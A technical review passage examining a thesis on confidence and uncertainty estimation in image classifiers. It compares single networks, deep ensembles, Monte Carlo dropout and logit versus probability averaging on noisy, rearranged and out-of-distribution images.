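Three of the datasets have ten classes each: MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs, and Fashion-MNIST's greyscale pictures of clothes, shoes and bags. The fourth, GTSRB, has 43 classes of German traffic signs, so its minimum confidence is about 2% instead of 10%. All the images were 32 by 32 pixels.

Njieutcheu Tassi used one type of convolutional network per dataset. The digit classifiers were VGGNets, which are plain stacks of layers. The clothing and traffic-sign classifiers were ResNets, which have shortcuts around groups of layers. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were DenseNets, in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier ones. A difference between datasets could therefore come from either the images or the network design.

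Each type came in two sizes. The small networks had two blocks of convolutional layers and 5 to 7 million parameters, while the large ones had five blocks and 21 to 31 million. The thesis lists the two GTSRB figures in reverse order, apparently by mistake. All the results below are for networks trained with strong regularisation, which included heavy dropout and randomly rotated, shifted and noisy training images. *Regularization Strength Impact on Neural Network Ensembles* (Njieutcheu Tassi, Börner and Triebel, 2022) compares this with weaker regularisation.

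Each ensemble had 20 networks, but each single-network result comes from one trained network. The thesis gives no standard deviations for the confidences, so the tables do not show how much they would vary between training runs.

### How the test images differ

The tests used 1,000 correctly classified test images from each of the four datasets, a swapped copy and a noisy copy of each image, and 1,000 CIFAR-100 photographs as out-of-distribution images for all four datasets. The photographs are much closer to the training images of the CIFAR-10 networks than to those of the digit networks, so they are a different kind of test for each dataset.

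To make a swapped image, Njieutcheu Tassi cut a picture into quarters and swapped the diagonally opposite ones. This is equivalent to shifting the picture by half its width and half its height, with whatever leaves one edge re-entering at the opposite edge. An object in the centre ends up in four pieces at the corners, but its local patterns stay intact except along the cuts.

The small networks average each feature over all positions before their final layers. This discards much of the information about where a pattern was, so they may still recognise some of the swapped objects. Njieutcheu Tassi does not report accuracy on these images, so average confidence may overstate the overconfidence, probably more for the small networks than for the large ones.

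The noisy images have added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 500, about twice the normal pixel range of 0 to 255. The noise does not completely erase the picture, because averaging over a block of 10 by 10 pixels reduces its standard deviation to 50, small enough to tell a white block from a black one. A network that guessed at random among ten classes would also match the original label about one time in ten. Some of the answers to noise may therefore be correct, though probably too few to justify a confidence near 100%.

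### Clipped or unclipped noise

Neither the thesis's appendix on the test images nor the 2022 workshop paper specifies whether the noisy pixels were clipped, with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 255 set to 255. If the noise was added on the 0-to-255 scale, it pushes about 80% of the values out of range, so clipping would change the images greatly.

With clipping, about 80% of the values would be exactly 0 or 255. The result would be a valid image that a badly damaged camera might produce, whereas no camera could produce the unclipped image. After division by 255, the values would have a standard deviation of about 0.46 with clipping and about 1.96 without it.

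Unclipped noise would bring the tests closer to the conditions of the ReLU theorem, which predicts extreme confidence for inputs far from the training data. Such noise would be about 3.5 times as far from a black image as uniform noise is. Hein and colleagues' digit network typically reached 99.9% confidence at a shorter distance than that, but their CIFAR-10 network reached it only farther away. Confidence near 100% on unclipped noise would therefore not be very surprising and would be weak evidence about valid images, while the same confidence on clipped noise would be more worrying.

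The preprocessing adds another uncertainty, because Njieutcheu Tassi both divided the pixel values by 255 and standardised the images. If this gave every image the same mean and standard deviation, the strength of the noise would hardly affect the network, even without clipping. The comparison between a single network and an ensemble is more reliable than the absolute figures, since both presumably received noise made in the same way.

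### One network against twenty

The table gives the average confidence of the single network, followed by that of the ensemble.

| Dataset | Size | CIFAR-100 photographs | Swapped images | Noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small | 35.64% → 39.82% | 74.89% → 61.20% | 100.00% → 51.25% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Small | 74.23% → 70.00% | 78.04% → 58.73% | 99.99% → 26.57% |
| MNIST | Small | 81.95% → 80.97% | 74.22% → 60.62% | 100.00% → 77.05% |
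| GTSRB | Small | 86.46% → 88.71% | 72.90% → 45.28% | 45.84% → 26.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | Large | 88.29% → 38.41% | 57.88% → 50.28% | 64.43% → 51.98% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Large | 70.40% → 49.83% | 53.34% → 55.71% | 99.73% → 58.04% |
| MNIST | Large | 60.86% → 55.95% | 61.58% → 52.59% | 99.30% → 81.46% |
| GTSRB | Large | 56.87% → 34.10% | 53.64% → 39.20% | 94.44% → 32.67% |

The ensemble was less confident in 21 of the 24 comparisons. The largest drops in confidence were mostly on noise. Three of the small single networks averaged at least 99.99% confidence on noise, compared with 97.5% to 99.3% on the images they classified correctly. A confidence threshold low enough to accept most of the correct answers would also have accepted nearly all the noise. The corresponding ensembles averaged 51%, 27% and 77% on noise.

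On correctly classified images, the ensemble's average confidence was within about three points of the single network's in all eight cases and higher in two, so the loss of confidence was not general. The ensembles were also more accurate in all eight cases, by 0.6 to 6.4 points on ordinary test images.

If every member were nearly certain about the noise images, an ensemble confidence of 27% would mean that about 5 of the 20 clothing networks agreed, and 77% would mean that about 15 of the 20 digit networks agreed. But we know the confidence of only one network of each kind. The ensemble members may have been less certain, and then some of the improvement would come from comparing the ensemble with an unusually confident single network rather than from disagreement among its members.

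The ensembles did better than single networks but often remained overconfident. Their average confidence was below the 50% target in 9 of 24 cases, compared with 2 of 24 for single networks. The small traffic-sign ensemble averaged 89% confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs, none of which shows a German traffic sign. On swapped images, the small single networks averaged 73% to 78% and the large ones 53% to 62%, possibly because the small networks still recognised some of the rearranged objects.

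### How much individual networks differ

The ensemble was more confident than the single network in three cases: the small CIFAR-10 and GTSRB networks on CIFAR-100 photographs, and the large Fashion-MNIST network on swapped images. Averaging probabilities cannot have caused this, because the ensemble's average confidence can never exceed the mean of its members' average confidences.

For the small CIFAR-10 networks, the ensemble's confidence averaged 39.82%, so its members' confidence must have averaged at least that much. The single network's confidence averaged 35.64%, at least 4.2 points below the average member's. By the same reasoning, the single network was at least 2.3 points less confident than the average member for GTSRB and at least 2.4 points less for Fashion-MNIST. These minimum gaps hold whether or not the single network was one of the 20 members.

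In other cases, the single network may have been more confident than the average member, which would exaggerate the benefit of the ensemble. The bound cannot be used to tell whether this happened, because ensemble confidence can be low either when very confident members disagree or when the members themselves have low confidence.

On CIFAR-100 photographs, the single CIFAR-10 networks were at 36% for the small size and 88% for the large size, but the ensembles were almost equal, at 40% and 38%. Perhaps the large networks are all very confident but often disagree, or perhaps the one large network in the table was unusual. Reporting each ensemble member's confidence would settle this. The 36% is also surprisingly low, since CIFAR-100 photographs look more like the training images than swapped or noisy pictures do.

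The earlier tests by Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues also indicate how much the results can vary. They used the same datasets except GTSRB, and the same types of network, also with strong regularisation, but with ensembles of five. The table shows the average confidence of the ensembles on noisy images.

| Dataset | 5 networks, 2022 | 20 small networks, thesis | 20 large networks, thesis |
|---|---|---|---|
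| CIFAR-10 | 39.42% | 51.25% | 51.98% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 81.39% | 26.57% | 58.04% |
| MNIST | 69.58% | 77.05% | 81.46% |

If all the networks had been trained in the same way, the ensembles of 20 should have been no more confident, on average, than the ensembles of five. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, they were more confident. On Fashion-MNIST, the three ensembles range from 27% to 81%. Some details of the training differed, such as where the networks normalised their internal values, so chance is not the only possible explanation. The results support the direction of the effect better than its size, so none of these percentages should be treated as typical of a dataset or a network design.

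### Adding noise to the features

Njieutcheu Tassi also tested three methods that disturb a network's internal features and average the resulting predictions. All three treat the network as two parts. The convolutional layers turn an image into a list of features, and the fully connected layers at the end, here called the head, turn those features into logits.

Monte Carlo dropout uses one network. It extracts the features once, then changes them at random 100 times and runs the head on each version. Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues give the formula:

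changed feature = feature × α × β

Here β is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so about half the features become zero. The factor α comes from a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and, at this dropout rate, a standard deviation of 1. It is negative about 16% of the time, so some of the surviving features change sign.

The mixture of Monte Carlo dropout applies Monte Carlo dropout to each of the 20 members of an ensemble and averages the 2,000 predictions. According to Njieutcheu Tassi, its weakness is that users have to choose the dropout rate, and the best rate depends on the dataset and the network. All the tests used a rate of 0.5.

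Monte Carlo averaging, which Tassi, Börner and Triebel (2023), in *Monte Carlo averaging for uncertainty estimation in neural networks*, also describe, needs no such choice. It disturbs each member's features with those of the other members. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the feature lists of three networks, the head of network 1 processes

x₁, (x₁ + x₂)/2 and (x₁ + x₃)/2

The other two heads do the same with their own features, which gives nine predictions to average. Twenty networks give 400 predictions. The result is the same every time because the procedure is not random.

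Features from one network are of little use to another network's head, since the tenth feature, for example, might respond to fur in one and to wheels in the other. When Njieutcheu Tassi gave the heads of a CIFAR-10 ensemble only features from other members, accuracy fell from 89.50% to 17.73%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. Mixing therefore gives a head its own features at half strength, plus something close to noise. Halving the features has roughly the same effect as a temperature of 2, so confidence should fall on every kind of image, including those the network classifies correctly.

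### Lower confidence on right answers too

The table averages the results over the four datasets and both network sizes. All the columns give average confidence except the last, which gives the expected calibration error on ordinary test images.

| Method | Correctly classified | CIFAR-100 photographs | Swapped | Noisy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 97.7% | 69.3% | 65.8% | 88.0% | 2.7% |
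| Monte Carlo dropout | 85.5% | 40.0% | 42.8% | 48.6% | 11.0% |
| Ensemble | 97.9% | 57.2% | 53.0% | 50.7% | 3.7% |
| Mixture of Monte Carlo dropout | 85.9% | 37.9% | 38.0% | 34.4% | 14.5% |
| Monte Carlo averaging | 85.1% | 40.6% | 37.1% | 38.6% | 16.1% |

Monte Carlo dropout with one network was less confident than the ensemble of 20 networks on CIFAR-100 photographs and swapped images in all eight cases. The ensemble was less confident on noise in five of the eight cases. Njieutcheu Tassi concludes that neither method is better in general, whereas several earlier studies favoured ensembles.

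That conclusion depends on treating low confidence on wrong answers as the goal. Dropout also lowered average confidence on right answers by 12 points, whereas the ensemble did not lower it. With the ensemble, average confidence was 47 points higher on right answers than on noise, compared with 37 points higher with dropout. For swapped images, the gap was 45 points with the ensemble and 43 with dropout. Dropout had the larger gap only for CIFAR-100 photographs, at 46 points against 41.

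By the same calculation, the two combined methods look less impressive. For the mixture, the differences are 48 points on CIFAR-100 photographs, 48 on swapped images and 51 on noise, which is 3 to 7 points more than for the ensemble. For Monte Carlo averaging, they are 44, 48 and 46 points, slightly better than the ensemble on the first two and slightly worse on noise. Njieutcheu Tassi reports in the thesis that both methods separate right answers from wrong ones better than an ensemble, but bases this on average confidence alone. Either AUROC or the error rate among accepted answers would show whether the ranking of answers by confidence improved.

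An ensemble with a temperature above 1 would have been a useful comparison, because it would also lower confidence on both right and wrong answers and would need hardly any extra computation. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how much of the improvement comes from disturbing the features and how much from making every prediction less confident.

The dropout results also provide the clearest evidence of differences between networks. On noise, the small digit network with Monte Carlo dropout had an average confidence of 34.76%, but the mixture over 20 such networks averaged 50.77%. The mixture averages its members' dropout predictions, so it can't be more confident than its members are on average. The average member must therefore have been at least 16 points more confident than the single network.

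### Calibration, accuracy and computing time

The sampling methods were badly calibrated on ordinary test images because they were underconfident. With the small CIFAR-10 networks, the mixture was right 86.67% of the time, but its average confidence was 57.58%. The difference of 29.09 points accounts for nearly all of its ECE of 29.10%.

Plain ensembles had the same problem in a milder form. Their ECE was higher than the single network's in five of the eight cases. For the large CIFAR-10 networks, it rose from 2.06% to 6.75%, because accuracy went up by four points while average confidence went down by three. One would expect this from averaging the probabilities of members that were already well calibrated.

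Tuning the members together might reduce this side effect. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, chose the weight decay, temperature and stopping point of training based on the performance of the whole ensemble instead of each network separately. This generally matched or improved performance, but they did not repeat the tests on noisy and swapped images.

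Disturbing the features can also change the predicted class. Monte Carlo dropout reduced the accuracy of the small CIFAR-10 network from 83.07% to 77.96%, and the mixture reduced the ensemble's accuracy from 89.46% to 86.67%. The large networks lost much less accuracy. Monte Carlo averaging stayed within about 0.6 points of the ensemble's accuracy in every case. Njieutcheu Tassi attributes this to mixed features resembling the originals more closely than dropout features do, and suggests that a better dropout rate might close the gap.

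The extra predictions take time. The table shows the mean time per test image for the CIFAR-10 networks.

| Method | Small networks | Large networks |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.03 s | 0.06 s |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.50 s | 1.33 s |
| Ensemble | 0.57 s | 1.22 s |
| Monte Carlo averaging | 2.46 s | 5.00 s |
| Mixture of Monte Carlo dropout | 10.58 s | 22.30 s |

Monte Carlo averaging was more than four times as fast as the mixture, mainly because it runs the heads 400 times instead of 2,000. It still took about four times as long as the plain ensemble. Monte Carlo dropout took roughly as long as the ensemble but needs only one trained network, so it requires less training and storage. Even the faster methods took half a second here, which would be too long for a robot or a car that has to react to each camera image, though newer hardware or more efficient code could shorten this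 considerably.

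## Averaging logits instead of probabilities, from 2022

The ensembles and dropout methods in these tests all averaged probabilities. An ensemble can instead average the logits and apply softmax once. This needs no extra computation and rarely changes the predicted class, but it can change the confidence a great deal. Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues compared the two methods in 2022 and found that logit averaging made ensembles much more confident about noise.

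### A geometric mean of the probabilities

The geometric mean of M numbers is the M-th root of their product. Since softmax divides exp(z_k) by the same total for every class, taking the geometric mean of the networks' probabilities for class k gives

(p_k of network 1 × … × p_k of network M)^(1/M) = exp(mean logit of class k) / C

where C is the geometric mean of the networks' totals. These values generally sum to less than one, so they have to be rescaled. C is the same for every class and cancels in the rescaling, which leaves the softmax of the mean logits. Logit averaging is therefore exactly a normalised geometric mean of the probabilities. *Coupled Ensembles of Neural Networks* (2017) gives a short derivation of the same result using logarithms.

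Take two networks that classify images as "cat" or "dog", where one gives "cat" a probability of 0.90 and the other 0.60. The geometric means are √(0.90 × 0.60) = 0.735 for "cat" and √(0.10 × 0.40) = 0.2 for "dog". Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives "cat" a probability of 0.79, whereas averaging the probabilities gives 0.75. An ensemble that averages logits can therefore be more confident than its members are on average, which is impossible with probability averaging.

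With three or more classes, an ensemble that averages logits can be more confident than any of its members. Suppose one network gives the probabilities (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and another gives (0.50, 0.01, 0.49). Each gives only 0.01 to the other's second most likely class, so averaging logits raises the first class to 0.78, while averaging probabilities leaves it at 0.50. In *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) compare the arithmetic mean to a logical OR, which keeps classes that are likely under any network, and the geometric mean to a logical AND, which favours classes that are plausible under all of them.

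### Why one network can outweigh the others

With two classes, logit averaging averages the networks' logit gaps and converts the result into a confidence. A network with a large gap can therefore outweigh several others. In probability averaging with M networks, each network can contribute at most 1/M to a class's averaged probability, however large its gap.

Suppose one network has the logits (20, 0) and another has (0, 4). The first network gives the first class a probability of almost 1, and the second gives the second class a probability of 0.98. Averaging these probabilities gives the first class 0.51. The mean logits are (10, 2), a gap of 8, so averaging logits instead gives the first class 0.9997.

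| Logits of the networks | Probability averaging | Logit averaging |
|---|---|---|
| (20, 0) and (0, 4) | first class, 0.51 | first class, 0.9997 |
| (3, 0) twice and (0, 10) once | first class, 0.64 | second class, 0.79 |
| (5, 0) four times and (0, 5) once | first class, 0.80 | first class, 0.95 |
| (10, 0, 0) and (0, 10, 0) | tie, 0.49998 | tie, 0.498 |

In the second row, one network determines the ensemble's prediction even though the other two disagree with it. In the third, all five networks have logit gaps of the same size, yet averaging logits still gives much higher confidence than averaging probabilities. The mean gap is sizeable because a majority of the networks favor the same class, so high confidence doesn't require one network with unusually large logits.

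Logit averaging can also be less confident than probability averaging, as in the last row. The mean logits there are (5, 5, 0). Each network put the third class 10 below its top class, but the average puts it only 5 below, so the third class gets slightly more probability. The effect grows when more networks disagree. If five networks each give a logit of 10 to a different one of ten classes and zero to the rest, the confidence is 0.20 with probability averaging and 0.18 with logit averaging. With two networks and two classes, logit averaging is never less confident than probability averaging.

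Averaging logits and averaging probabilities use the same information but take different kinds of mean. Softmax discards only a constant that all the classes share, and that constant cancels in logit averaging anyway. The geometric-mean identity therefore gives the logit-averaged result from the probabilities alone, apart from rounding. This contradicts the suggestion by Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues that logit averaging raises confidence because softmax loses information about the size of the logits.

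### The two averages far from the training data

Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU network's confidence tends to 1 in almost every direction as the pixel values grow. Their theorem also applies to a logit-averaged ensemble of ReLU networks, because the ensemble is itself one large ReLU network in which the members run side by side and a final layer averages their logits.

The reason is easiest to see with two classes. Far enough along a ray, the gap of network m is

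distance × s_m + c_m

where s_m is a fixed slope and c_m a constant. The mean gap is then the distance times the mean slope, plus the mean constant. Unless the slopes cancel exactly, this gap grows without limit and the confidence tends to 1.

Probability averaging converts each network's gap into a probability before averaging. Each network's confidence in its own prediction then tends to 1, and the ensemble's confidence tends to the share of networks that predict the leading class. The table shows this for five networks with constants of zero, three with a slope of 0.5 and two with a slope of −0.5.

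| Distance | Probability averaging | Logit averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.99995 |

The two methods can also end up predicting different classes. If four networks have a slope of 0.1 and one has a slope of −0.5, the mean slope is −0.02. Probability averaging then tends to 0.8 for the class that the four networks predict, while logit averaging tends to 1 for the other class. If all the networks predict the same class, both methods tend to 1 for that class.

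As with a single network, these limits may lie far outside the range of valid pixel values. They matter more for the tests on noisy images if Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues did not clip the noise.

### The 2022 comparison

Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues trained five networks per dataset and tested the plain ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout and the mixture of the two, with 100 dropout passes per network. The table gives average confidence for networks trained with strong regularisation, first with probability averaging and then with logit averaging. Both averaging methods presumably combine the same trained networks, so random variation between training runs should matter less here than in the comparison of one network with twenty.

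| Dataset | Method | Correctly classified | CIFAR-100 photographs | Swapped | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble | 93.94% → 96.63% | 35.39% → 40.08% | 51.84% → 56.03% | 39.42% → 58.69% |
| CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 81.39% → 88.45% | 31.61% → 33.27% | 40.39% → 44.69% | 44.83% → 69.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mixture | 79.48% → 89.53% | 22.81% → 23.83% | 36.26% → 40.67% | 28.01% → 33.08% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ensemble | 88.01% → 90.16% | 55.48% → 63.21% | 59.30% → 67.91% | 81.39% → 99.82% |
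| Fashion-MNIST | Dropout | 79.39% → 83.76% | 47.08% → 50.36% | 55.75% → 59.29% | 41.23% → 65.79% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Mixture | 76.40% → 83.76% | 42.76% → 49.09% | 45.73% → 52.70% | 51.31% → 94.58% |
| MNIST | Ensemble | 99.09% → 99.55% | 57.16% → 80.45% | 51.96% → 62.01% | 69.58% → 88.84% |
| MNIST | Dropout | 95.12% → 97.11% | 64.36% → 69.17% | 58.92% → 62.84% | 97.95% → 99.53% |
| MNIST | Mixture | 95.37% → 98.17% | 48.89% → 63.56% | 43.53% → 49.39% | 57.17% → 78.14% |

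Logit averaging raised confidence in all 36 comparisons. The average rise was about 4 points on correctly classified images, 6 on swapped images, 7 on CIFAR-100 photographs and 20 on noise.

The worst results were on noisy Fashion-MNIST. The ensemble's confidence rose from 81.39% to 99.82%, well above its 90.16% on images that it classified correctly. The dropout mixture's confidence rose from 51.31% to 94.58%, and its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones fell from 84.80% to 42.42%. With probability averaging, a confidence threshold would have removed much of the noise. With logit averaging, wrong answers usually had the higher confidence, so a threshold would have removed right answers first. (The abstract assigns the mixture's confidence figures to MNIST, but the table and the main text place them under Fashion-MNIST.)

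Logit averaging raises confidence on right answers as well as wrong ones, so it does not always worsen the separation between them. The gap in average confidence between right and wrong answers shrank in all nine comparisons for the plain ensemble, but grew in 10 of 18 for the two dropout methods. For example, the CIFAR-10 mixture's average confidence was higher on right answers than on CIFAR-100 photographs by 57 points with probability averaging and 66 points with logit averaging. Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues report AUROC only for the mixture on noisy Fashion-MNIST, so the effect on ranking in the other cases is uncertain.

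### What logit averaging does to dropout

The dropout methods may behave differently because logit averaging cancels much of the randomness they add. *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks* (2013) describes a case where it cancels all of it. If a network has a single softmax layer and dropout removes half of its inputs at random, the normalised geometric mean of the predictions over all dropout patterns equals the output of one ordinary pass with the weights halved. In networks with several layers, this is only an approximation, though it seems to work especially well with ReLUs and similar units.

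Averaging the logits from a hundred dropout passes should therefore give roughly the same answer as one network without dropout but with weaker features. Averaging probabilities keeps the disagreement between passes, which lowers the confidence. Suppose half the passes have a gap of 12 and the other half have a gap of −4. The mean gap is 4, so logit averaging gives a confidence of 0.98, while probability averaging gives 0.51.

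*Pushing the bounds of dropout* (2018) argues that the arithmetic and geometric means belong to different probabilistic models, and that dropout training maximises a lower bound on the objectives of both, so either mean can be a correct choice for dropout.

### Do noisy images enlarge the logits?

Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues argue that confidence rises so much on noise because noise can make some networks' logits very large, and these networks then dominate the mean. Their paper illustrates this with an example of four networks, one of which has much larger logits than the others. For noise, the paper reports confidences but not logits, so larger logits are a proposed explanation rather than a measured result.

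Njieutcheu Tassi returned to the question in his thesis and plotted average logit values for the large CIFAR-10 networks. He reports that the ensemble's values were larger on noisy images. The ensemble's confidence on these images rose from about 50% to about 85% when he averaged logits instead of probabilities.

This supports the explanation only weakly. The plot covers one dataset and shows average logits, whereas confidence depends only on the gaps between logits. Plotting the gap between the top logit and the others would be more informative, especially for each network separately. A majority with ordinary gaps can also produce a large rise, as in the example of four networks outvoting one. Rescaling every network's logits to the same spread before averaging should remove most of the rise if unusually large gaps in a few networks cause it, but not if majorities do.

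### Better calibration for underconfident networks

The same rise in confidence can help on ordinary test images. Strong regularisation left the networks underconfident. Averaging their probabilities did nothing to correct this, but averaging their logits brought confidence closer to accuracy. The table shows the results for plain ensembles of five, including some trained with weak regularisation.

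| Regularisation | Dataset | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | CIFAR-10 | 89.52% → 89.60% | 84.31% → 87.97% | 5.23% → 2.47% |
| Strong | Fashion-MNIST | 92.70% → 92.58% | 87.86% → 90.16% | 5.15% → 2.86% |
| Strong | MNIST | 99.04% → 99.04% | 98.24% → 98.89% | 1.03% → 0.52% |
| Weak | CIFAR-10 | 88.67% → 88.88% | 89.43% → 96.17% | 3.03% → 7.40% |
| Weak | Fashion-MNIST | 94.49% → 94.58% | 95.86% → 98.43% | 1.98% → 4.11% |

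Logit averaging roughly halved the calibration error for the strongly regularised networks but more than doubled it for the weakly regularised ones. Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues call the weakly regularised networks overconfident, but with probability averaging, the CIFAR-10 ensemble's confidence was less than one percentage point above its accuracy. Averaging probabilities had probably already corrected most of the members' overconfidence, and averaging logits brought it back.

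The thesis repeats the comparison with 20 large, strongly regularised networks per dataset. It adds German traffic signs and Monte Carlo averaging, the method that mixes features between networks. Logit averaging lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) in all 16 combinations of dataset and method, and changed accuracy by at most about a tenth of a point. The traffic-sign mixture had the largest relative improvement, from an ECE of 9.05% to 1.52%. The plain traffic-sign ensemble improved little because its average confidence went from 2.1 points below its accuracy to 1.8 points above it.

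An engineer can also correct underconfidence by averaging the probabilities and then applying a temperature below 1. This raises confidence on noise too. With two classes, a temperature of 0.5 turns a four-to-one vote of 0.80 into 0.94. But each network still contributes no more than its share of the average, so a divided vote cannot approach certainty as the members' logit gaps grow. Neither the 2022 paper nor the thesis tests this method, so it is unclear how much of the harm on noise it would avoid at the same calibration error.

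### Which average fits familiar images better

Razafindralambo and colleagues treat the two methods as cases of a generalised mean, which raises each probability to a power r, averages the results across networks, takes the r-th root and rescales the class probabilities to sum to one. Setting r to 1 gives probability averaging, and letting r approach 0 gives logit averaging. The mean approaches the maximum of the networks' probabilities when r is very large, and the minimum when r is very negative.

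They prove that for any r between 0 and 1, the ensemble's log probability for the true class is at least the mean of its members' log probabilities on every image. Outside this range, the guarantee fails for some sets of predictions. In the case of logit averaging, the logarithm of the geometric mean before rescaling equals the mean of the members' log probabilities. A geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean, and the arithmetic means sum to one over the classes, so the geometric means sum to at most one. Rescaling them to sum to one therefore never lowers them.

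In experiments by Razafindralambo and colleagues with ensembles of ten, the best value of r depended on the data. It was between 0.3 and 0.5 for photographs of skin lesions, a dataset dominated by one common class, between 0.6 and 1 for film reviews, and about 1.4 for CIFAR-100, slightly outside the guaranteed range. Neither logit averaging nor probability averaging was better on every dataset. They also cite a 2023 comparison by Buchanan and others, in which logit averaging did better on data with many rare classes.

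These results concern the probability of the true class, so they don't apply to images of noise or of objects outside the classifier's classes, which have no true class. This measure therefore doesn't penalize an ensemble for becoming almost certain about a square of noise.

### Would temperature scaling solve the problem?

Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues leave open whether calibrating the networks, or the averaged logits, with temperature scaling would change their findings. If every network uses the same temperature, dividing the logits by it before averaging gives the same result as dividing the averaged logits afterwards. Either way, the scaling lowers the confidence but leaves the relative influence of the networks unchanged, so a network with a huge gap on a noise image still dominates the average.

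A temperature applied at the end is also unlikely to fix the ranking. It can change which of two images has the higher confidence only when there are more than two classes, because confidence then also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes, and even then the effect seems small. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, found that a temperature applied after probability averaging had no effect on their two measures of ranking. An ensemble whose confidence averages 99.82% on noise and 90.16% on its correct answers would probably remain more confident about the noise at any temperature.

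Giving each network its own temperature could help more, because logit averaging then becomes a weighted average. A network whose gaps are always too large would get a high temperature and therefore less weight. But the temperatures are set using familiar images, so they cannot correct a network whose gaps are normal on those images and extreme only on noise.

Fredsgaard and Schmidt point out that scaling the logits before averaging the probabilities can change the predicted class, while scaling the averaged prediction cannot. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, compared calibrating each network first with calibrating the combined prediction. According to *Asymmetric Duos* (Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss, 2025), they found that calibrating the combined prediction gave better probabilities.

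*Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (2022) combines a standard network with one trained to be robust. Calibrating both on familiar data and then averaging their probabilities gave higher accuracy on shifted images than adding their logits or averaging uncalibrated probabilities. On familiar images, the three methods were about equally accurate.

*Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) reports a different ranking of averaging methods on CREMA-D, a collection of recordings of actors expressing emotions. Its ensembles combine networks that each receive only one kind of input, such as sound or video. Logit averaging was the most accurate method at every ensemble size from two to eight, followed by averaging calibrated probabilities and then uncalibrated ones. Logit averaging gives more influence to a network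 with large gaps between its logits, which helps when those gaps reflect real evidence, as they may when the sound is clear and the picture is not.

### Between the two averages

Heiss and colleagues provide a way to adjust how much disagreement counts. Their method, JUCAL, replaces the logits of each network with

[(1 − c₂) × mean logits + c₂ × own logits] / c₁

and then averages the softmax probabilities. The constant c₁ is an ordinary temperature. The constant c₂ moves each network towards the ensemble's mean or away from it. At c₂ = 0, all the networks have the same logits, so the result is logit averaging. At c₂ = 1, each keeps its own logits, so the result is probability averaging. Values above 1 exaggerate the disagreement. For the logits (20, 0) and (0, 4) with c₁ = 1, the confidence is 0.9997 at c₂ = 0, 0.94 at c₂ = 0.5 and 0.51 at c₂ = 1.

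JUCAL chooses both constants to maximize the likelihood of the true labels of held-out images. If the networks agree closely on familiar images, a large c₂ has little effect on those images but lowers confidence on images where the networks disagree. A single temperature cannot do this because it affects every image. Heiss and colleagues tested the method on text and image classifiers. On most text datasets, an ensemble of five with JUCAL did better than an ensemble of 50 with temperature scaling, and JUCAL also improved the ranking of answers.

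Far from the data, the limit that the confidence approaches depends on c₂. For the five ReLU networks with slopes of 0.5 and −0.5, any c₂ below 1/6 makes all five predict the same class, so the confidence tends to 1. Above 1/6, two networks still predict the other class, and the confidence tends to 0.6. JUCAL fits c₂ on familiar images, so the fitted value is not guaranteed to work well on noise.

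### Averaged logits as a detection score

Averaging logits can still help a detector that uses raw logits instead of softmax confidence. *Diversifying Deep Ensembles* (2023) averages the members' logits and scores each image by the largest average. This improved detection for the existing ensemble methods in its comparison, which had previously averaged probabilities. The members' logits had similar scales on the familiar data, so no single network dominated the score.

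Disagreement between networks lowers the largest mean logit even when the confidence computed from the mean logits stays high. If two networks both output the logits (20, 0), the largest mean logit is 20. If the second network outputs (0, 4) instead, the largest mean logit falls to 10, but the confidence is still 0.9997.

*On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) computes the energy score for each network separately and averages the scores. In its comparison, this detected unfamiliar images best, ahead of scores based on softmax outputs. The gain does not depend on the networks choosing different classes, because logits of (10, 0, 0) and (0, 10, 0) have the same energy score, so their average is the same as if the networks agreed. The paper attributes the gain to the networks making detection errors on different images, so that averaging lets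 them compensate for one another.

### Current practice

Researchers still average both probabilities and logits, and sometimes call either method a "deep ensemble". Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced deep ensembles with probability averaging, but in 2025 Zhou and colleagues cite them while defining a deep ensemble as the mean of the networks' logits. A result for "a deep ensemble" can therefore refer to either method, and the choice affects confidence on noise.

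The Asymmetric Duos of Zhou and colleagues pair a large pretrained network with a much smaller one, which adds as little as 10 to 20% to the computation. The output is a weighted sum of the two networks' logits, with the weights chosen on held-out images. For example, a ConvNeXt with 89 million parameters and 84.1% ImageNet accuracy could be paired with a network that has 9 million parameters and 79.7% accuracy. If the small network doesn't help, its weight can fall to zero. With equal weights, very mismatched pairs did worse than the large network alone.

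In almost all cases, the pairs separated right answers from wrong ones better than the large network did. This was true even when Zhou and colleagues kept the large network's answers and used the pair only for the confidence, so higher accuracy was not the only reason. Logit averaging evidently does not harm ranking in general. But the tests compared the pairs with single networks, not with averaged probabilities, and used photographs of known classes, including newly collected and shifted ones. Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues found the fall in AUROC on heavy noise.

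Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues recommend averaging probabilities for safety-critical uses. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) does this for medical scans, fitting a separate temperature to each of six networks and then averaging their calibrated probabilities.

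## Training regimes and confidence on unfamiliar images, 2018 to 2026

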